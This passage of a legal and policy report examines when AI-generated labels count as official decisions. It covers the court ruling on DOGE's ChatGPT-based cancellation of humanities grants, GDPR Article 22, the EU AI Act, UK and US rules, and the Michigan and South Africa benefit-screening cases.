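McMahon rejected the argument, noting that DOGE chose the tool, wrote the prompt and set the criterion. Fox also pasted the explanations word for word into the lists of grants to cancel and defended several of them under oath. She further held that once the government adopts an AI system's classifications as part of its official actions, they are the government's own for constitutional purposes. She compared the argument to a lawyer blaming ChatGPT for invented case citations.

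If Fox had carefully read every answer and agreed with it, the government would still have been responsible for the decision and would have made it on the same criterion. Review could have helped only if the reviewers had been willing to reject answers and had applied a lawful test.

The judge's rule is limited to constitutional claims against a government that adopts the labels. The plaintiffs did not sue OpenAI, so the ruling does not address a supplier's liability. Because it comes from a trial court, other judges can find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

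### What better accuracy would have changed

If DOGE had agreed on a definition of DEI and used a model that applied it perfectly, the whaling museum and the plastics history would have received a "No", and the official reasons for cancelling grants would have looked less absurd. But most of the correctly labelled grants would probably still have been cancelled, since few grants not marked as DEI survived.

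More accurate labels would not have resolved any of the three legal objections. A model that identified exactly the projects expressing a disfavoured view would have made the viewpoint discrimination more precise. DOGE would still have had no authority over the grants. An accurate label for a project's subject also would not show whether the grantee had broken the terms of the award, which was the usual reason for the few terminations that a long-serving NEH official could remember.

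The government opposed a class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected. It argued that the court would have to check whether the DEI label was right for each grant. McMahon replied that accuracy did not matter, because the label led to cancellation whether or not it was correct. She cited *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), in which the Supreme Court let a police officer sue over a demotion even though his superiors were mistaken about his political activity.

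The errors would matter more in a lawful use of the same labels. If NEH's chairperson wanted to know how much the agency had spent on a subject before setting priorities for the next round, a model that labeled Boston Pops recordings and a Dutch colonial house "Yes" would badly overstate the total. For that purpose, the right remedies would be to define the subject and check a random sample of the labels.

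### What happened to the grants

McMahon had temporarily blocked the cancellations in 2025 and barred the government from spending the money elsewhere. Her final order declares the cancellations void, requires the government to withdraw the letters and notify every affected grantee, and forbids it to cancel the same grants again on similar grounds. The order covers all affected grantees because she certified the class.

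The order does not require the government to pay anyone. Under the Tucker Act, contract claims against the government for more than $10,000 belong in a specialised court, the Court of Federal Claims. The government's strongest argument was that the whole case belonged there. In 2025 the Supreme Court issued two emergency orders that largely favoured the government in similar disputes over grants. McMahon found that those orders did not govern her case because they concerned claims under an administrative statute, while she was deciding constitutional claims and DOGE's lack of authority. To avoid the problem, she left the plaintiffs' claims under that statute undecided.

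A federal appeals court made a similar distinction in August 2026 when it blocked the administration's mass freeze on Biden-era grants but held that agencies cannot be forced to pay them out (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*).

The government had 60 days to appeal McMahon's judgment. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) and PBS's *Judge finds Trump’s DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* were published when she ruled, before that deadline. The plaintiffs have a separate appeal over NEH's closed offices and abolished programmes, issues McMahon removed from the case in 2025.

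A grantee with a reinstated award may therefore still have to sue in another court for the money. William Goldstein, who was writing a biography of the AIDS activist Larry Kramer, had received $50,000 of a $60,000 grant when the cancellation letter came. The grant period ended in August 2025, more than eight months before the ruling.

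## When the law treats a label as a decision

The judge in the humanities-grants case held the government responsible for ChatGPT's labels because officials had adopted them in their lists of grants to cancel. In most agencies, though, a model labels a record, and an official later opens the file, decides what to do and signs. Laws on automated decisions give people rights such as an explanation, a chance to object and a new review by a person, but they were written mainly for decisions that no official signs.

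Legislators and courts have set different thresholds for when a label counts as a decision, all of them between counting only the final signature and counting every label. Counting only the signature would let an agency avoid these rules by having someone approve whatever the model produced, while counting every label would require the agency to give an explanation each time software sorted a letter into the right folder.

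### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or religion. A label such as "mental ill health" would normally count as health data.

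*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a score that one company produced and another acted on. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman identified as OQ asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

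The Court disagreed. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, and that the score was plainly automated. The effect on the person was serious because, according to the German court that referred the case, a bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. Calculating the score is therefore itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it, and is prohibited unless an exception applies.

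Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. A company that sells risk labels to a welfare agency would be in much the same position as SCHUFA.

It is less clear how the ruling applies to an agency that runs its own model. The Court stressed that the case involved three parties, whereas an agency that holds both the label and the file can explain both. But the caseworker may rely on the label as heavily as the bank relied on the score, so a court could extend the reasoning. According to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court took the evidence of reliance from the referring court's description. The Court set no percentage at which reliance counts as strong.

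How often an official agrees with a label is, by itself, a poor measure of how much the official relies on it. If a label is right 97% of the time, caseworkers who read every file carefully would agree with it in about 97% of cases, and caseworkers who accepted every label without opening the file would agree in 100%. Both groups could be described as following the label in almost all cases, and they would differ only in the 3% where it is wrong.

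A label that falls outside Article 22 is still personal data. The GDPR requires the agency to keep it accurate and, subject to exceptions, lets the person see it and ask for a correction. These rights do not depend on who made the final decision. A parent who knows to ask may find them more useful than arguing about whether the caseworker's involvement was real.

### Which labels the AI Act covers

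The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems according to their intended use. A list in the Act, Annex III, names the uses that are normally "high-risk". Several are close to the cases in this report:

- deciding whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits or services, or whether to reduce or withdraw them
- assessing the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations, or profiling people in the course of one
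- helping authorities examine asylum applications
- helping a court research and interpret the facts and the law

A system stays on this list even if a person makes the final decision, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's reading of the European Commission's draft guidelines. Another firm, Wilson Sonsini, gives the example of a recruitment tool that only supports a human recruiter. The AI Act is therefore broader in this respect than Article 22, which applies only to solely automated decisions.

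Article 6(3) then exempts some systems that do not pose a significant risk of harm, for example because they do not materially influence the outcome. The system must do one of the following:

1. perform a narrow procedural task
2. improve the result of work that a person has already completed
3. detect patterns in earlier decisions without replacing the human assessment
4. prepare for an assessment that a person will make

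The Act's introductory recitals give sorting incoming documents into categories and finding duplicate applications as examples of narrow procedural tasks, and indexing, searching and translating files as examples of preparatory tasks. The document-sorting example fits a model that labels records by type, such as "medical report", where an error puts a page in the wrong folder. It applies less clearly to a label such as "uncooperative", because the model is still sorting text into categories but the category describes the person in the record.

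Under the guidelines, agencies would read the exemptions narrowly, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. A system also does not qualify for the exemption if it is part of a larger system whose combined output materially influences a decision about an individual. An agency therefore could not exempt a labelling model by calling its work preparatory if a second model used the labels to predict the risk to a child.

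The exemption also never applies to a listed system that profiles people, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or behaviour. Most of the labels that agencies would want from a case record could meet this broad definition. The table shows how the law would probably treat some of the outputs described earlier if an agency in the EU used them.

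| Output | Probable position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Document type, such as "court letter" | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| "Mentions alcohol", used only to count cases | Outside the list, because nobody uses it to decide about a person |
| "Mentions alcohol", used to assess a claim for support | Probably high-risk, since it helps to evaluate a person's behaviour or health |
| "Lack of cooperation", used to withdraw a service | High-risk, because it is profiling for a listed use |
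| Summary of an asylum interview | Probably high-risk, because choosing what to include can influence the decision |

A summary has to leave things out, whereas a translation is supposed to keep everything. This weakens the argument an agency could make that summarizing, like translating, is only preparation. The legal opinion on the Home Office's tool relies on a similar distinction between indexing evidence and writing new text about it.

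The same label appears twice in the table with different results because classification under the Act depends on the intended purpose. An agency that first collects labels for statistics and later shows them to caseworkers has changed the purpose and needs to reconsider the classification.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) leave it to the provider to decide whether a system is high-risk, under the supervision of market authorities. The provider is the company or body that develops the system or puts it into service under its own name. It cannot avoid the high-risk rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes them. An agency that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one can itself become the provider. A caseworker's manager who writes a prompt for a chatbot and uses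 the answers to assess benefit claims might therefore take on a provider's duties.

These guidelines are not binding. The Commission published them for consultation in May 2026, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Providers that rely on the exemption must still register the system in an EU database and document why the exemption applies. The 2026 amendments kept the registration requirement but reduced the information providers must submit. They also confirm that national authorities can request the provider's assessment. Outsiders can use the database to find exempt systems, but the providers' reasons may not be public.

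### What Article 14 requires, and from when

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. Agencies that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

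Article 14 is better than only requiring a signature, but it leaves much of Green's criticism unanswered. An agency could train its staff about automation bias and give them an override button without knowing how many wrong labels they catch. The training may also do little to reduce anchoring, which can happen whether or not reviewers know that a suggestion came from AI. A seeded-error test would be good evidence that the oversight works, but Article 14 does not specifically require one.

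In an article on asylum, Johari objects that Article 14 lets member states drop the requirement that two people separately verify a high-risk system's output when the system is for policing, migration or asylum. That requirement covers only remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. The Act never required two reviewers for labels or summaries of case records, so the exemption doesn't affect them.

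Johari objects more strongly to the delay. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, the rules apply from 2 August 2028.

If an agency puts a system into service before 2 December 2027, the rules apply only once the system's design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that started using a labelling model in November 2027 could therefore have more than two and a half years to comply. Replacing the model with a newer one might end that period early if the change counted as significant.

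In the meantime, data-protection law and ordinary rules on fair procedure apply, as does the ban on returning refugees to persecution in asylum claims. Johari argues that these do not fill the gap, because none of them requires an authority to check, before using a model, that its training data represent the people it will assess. The GDPR does require accurate data, but a claimant usually has to discover an error before anyone corrects it.

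### The United Kingdom's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. The UK now generally allows solely automated decisions with safeguards, whereas the EU prohibits them with exceptions. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health information.

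The new law defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". This makes explicit that a person who approves the output without considering it does not count, a point EU law leaves to interpretation. Organisations must also consider how far a decision rests on profiling when they judge whether the involvement was meaningful.

The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft published for consultation on 31 March, explains how the regulator interprets these provisions. The law firm Wiggin reports that the ICO proposes defining "decision" broadly. The legal directory Chambers and Partners, writing about recruitment, says a human reviewer must be able to influence the outcome before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Someone who only reviews complaints afterwards would not meet that standard, though such a review could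 be one of the safeguards.

Those safeguards apply when a significant decision is solely automated. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them make their case, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. Under the UK test, these duties don't cover a claimant whose caseworker relied partly on a machine's summary, and that claimant may never learn that the summary existed. Asylum claimants may be in this position, because the Home Office maintains in its policy on asylum summaries that caseworkers make the decisions.

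Organisations can also document a reviewer's authority to change an outcome more easily than they can document its use. A caseworker may have full power to reject a label but little time to review it, with 40 other files to finish by Friday. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) found evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Federal rules in the United States

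The United States has no general federal law like Article 22. The main instruction on federal agencies' own use of AI is memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued on 3 April 2025. It classes a use of AI as "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects, for example on someone's civil rights or access to government services.

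Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who use it, keep people accountable for the results and offer those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had one year to meet these requirements or stop using such systems, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver.

"Principal basis" resembles the Court of Justice's phrase "draws strongly". Both depend on how much the output contributed to the decision, so either can apply even when an official is involved. But the Court of Justice was interpreting a right that people can enforce, while M-25-21 is an instruction from one part of the government to another. Each agency classifies its own systems and lists its uses of AI in a public inventory. If an agency concludes that a label is only one of several things an official considers, it can leave the label out of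 the high-impact category, and the person the label describes cannot sue under the memorandum to change the classification.

The memorandum could do little for the humanities grantees because it appeared in the same week as their cancellation letters. It also does not bind state or county agencies, which run most American child-protection and unemployment services. People dealing with those agencies depend on state law and on the constitutional right to due process, which generally means notice and a fair chance to respond before the government takes something away.

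### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency shows what can happen when people have little chance to contest a label. In October 2013 it began using MiDAS, a system without a language model, to detect fraud. When the figures a claimant and an employer had reported did not match, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer checked. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, or chose certain answers, the system recorded fraud.

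After a fraud finding, a person had to repay the benefit and a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest. The state took the money from wages and tax refunds. Many people first learned of the accusation when the deductions began.

The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in 2015 and had staff review the old ones. By December 2016 they had reviewed 22,427 cases decided by MiDAS alone and found no fraud in 93% of them. The full review, finished in 2017, covered 62,784 cases.

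| How the agency had found fraud | Cases | Share wrong | Wrong findings, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The precision of the automatic findings was therefore about 15%. Findings that involved a person were much more accurate, but more than four in ten were still wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the difference does not show how much the staff improved accuracy. A law that protected people only from automatic findings would have excluded nearly 10,000 wrong accusations.

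The system was weak partly because it treated mismatched records and unanswered letters as proof of intent to deceive. A mismatch can come from an employer's typing error or from spreading a worker's pay evenly over weeks in which it was not earned. A person may not reply because the letter went to an old address. The system's assumption resembles the Zurich rule that counted missing information about a parent as cooperation, though here the assumption harmed the person.

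Michigan's legislature later barred the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer had identified a discrepancy in earnings. An employee must examine the facts and reach an independent conclusion. This requires more than human involvement, because an employee who only confirms the computer's answer has not reached an independent conclusion. Claimants also sued for breach of due process, and the state agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle.

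### South Africa's grant checks

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020, pays R370 a month, about $23, to people with almost no income. Regulations passed in 2022 limited applications to an online form, and the social security agency automatically checked applicants against government databases and their bank accounts.

Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) reports that the bank check counted deposits as income, although a deposit might be a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. A program could read every bank statement correctly and still give the wrong label, because the rule defined income badly. The same happened with the grants that ChatGPT labelled as DEI after reading their descriptions accurately.

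The article reports 16 million recipients when the grant began and 5.6 million in 2022, and attributes the fall to the new process. The regulations also tightened the income limit in 2022, so the fall does not measure how many eligible people the automatic checks rejected.

A think tank and the campaign group #PayTheGrants won *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) in the North Gauteng High Court. Judge Leonard Twala declared several regulations unconstitutional, including those that required online-only applications and bank and database checks. The ruling rests on the constitutional right to social assistance, so the applicants had to show that the process excluded people entitled to assistance, not that a decision was solely automated.

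The government appealed, which suspended the order (Daily Maverick, 2026), and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The applicants claimed that the databases had an error rate of 33% and that the agency rejected 99% of internal appeals (Roberts, 2026). If both figures are right, the appeals were correcting very few of the errors. The state defended the regulations and warned that the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*. The judges asked whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones, internet access or digital skills.

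The court had not ruled by 25 November, when Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the government was holding back a permanent income-support policy until it did. About 8 million people receive the grant. The Institute for Economic Justice alleges in *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) that the Treasury has meanwhile pressed the agency to extend similar checks to grants for children, disabled people and older people. The institute is a party to the case, but its complaint shows the risk of a slow appeal, since the agency may be using the disputed method for many more people by the time the court rules.

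The EU's AI Act might not cover a system like Michigan's or South Africa's, because the Commission's draft guidelines say that not all software that makes automated decisions is AI. Article 22 of the GDPR is not limited to AI. An agency that replaced a language model with fixed rules could therefore fall outside the AI Act without making its decisions any more accurate.

### One label under each set of rules

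An invented case shows how these tests differ. A father misses four of ten appointments with a child-protection agency because his employer keeps changing his shifts. The caseworker's reports record each absence and note, in one sentence on page 6, that he phoned to rebook. A model reads the reports and labels him "non-cooperative parent". Three weeks later a new caseworker sees the label at the top of the file, reads the latest report and recommends placing his daughter in foster care. A court will make the final decision.

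How much the label matters depends on what the new caseworker did with it.

| What the caseworker did | Article 22 of the GDPR | UK test |
|---|---|---|
| Read all the reports and formed a view before seeing the label | The label is not the decision | Meaningful involvement |
| Saw the label, then read only the latest report | Depends on how strongly the recommendation rested on the label | Doubtful |
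| Copied the label into the recommendation | Possibly an automated decision, if the court in turn relies on it | Little or no involvement by the caseworker |

The court's role makes Article 22 harder to apply. A judge who hears the father and examines the reports makes a human decision, even if the caseworker did not. But the judge may read in the recommendation only that the father "has not cooperated", with no reason to suspect that this statement came from a model. McDonald was in a similar position at the humanities agency when he read ChatGPT's explanations without knowing their source.

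If a court treated the label as an automated decision, the agency would have difficulty defending it under EU law. The agency has no contract with the father, and his consent would hardly be free while he risked losing his daughter, so it would need a national law that authorised the practice and protected his interests. A recital to the GDPR also states that such decisions should not concern a child. Recitals do not bind courts as articles do, but this one would weigh against the agency.

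It is less certain whether the AI Act would treat the label as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention child protection. The agency's use might still fall under the heading for public services if the label affected what help the family received, or under the heading for justice if the agency prepared the label on a court's behalf. In either case, the agency could not rely on the exemption for preparatory tasks, because the label is profiling. The list clearly covers reducing a benefit, but it does not clearly cover removing a child, which is at least as serious.

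In the United States, M-25-21 would not apply to a county agency. The father would rely on the hearing, where due process entitles him to contest the evidence. That right protects him only if his lawyer learns that the statement about cooperation came from a model and asks to see the reports it was based on.

The agency could measure whether its caseworkers decide for themselves by comparing how often they follow the label with how often experts find it correct when they check without seeing the model's answer. In the Zurich study, experts disagreed with 28% of the flags on fathers. If this agency's label were equally unreliable, about 72 of every 100 flagged fathers would really be uncooperative. If caseworkers followed the label for 92 of those 100, they must have accepted at least 20 wrong flags, which would be strong evidence of reliance. The same 92% follow rate would not be strong evidence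 if the label were 95% accurate.

A caseworker who reads the whole file first would probably find the sentence on page 6, but the father already knows that he phoned. The UK safeguards would let him say so if the decision counted as solely automated. Even if it didn't, he could learn of the label by asking for his file under the GDPR's right of access. Without waiting for either, the agency could send him the label and the passages behind it before the caseworker makes a recommendation, and ask whether anything is missing.
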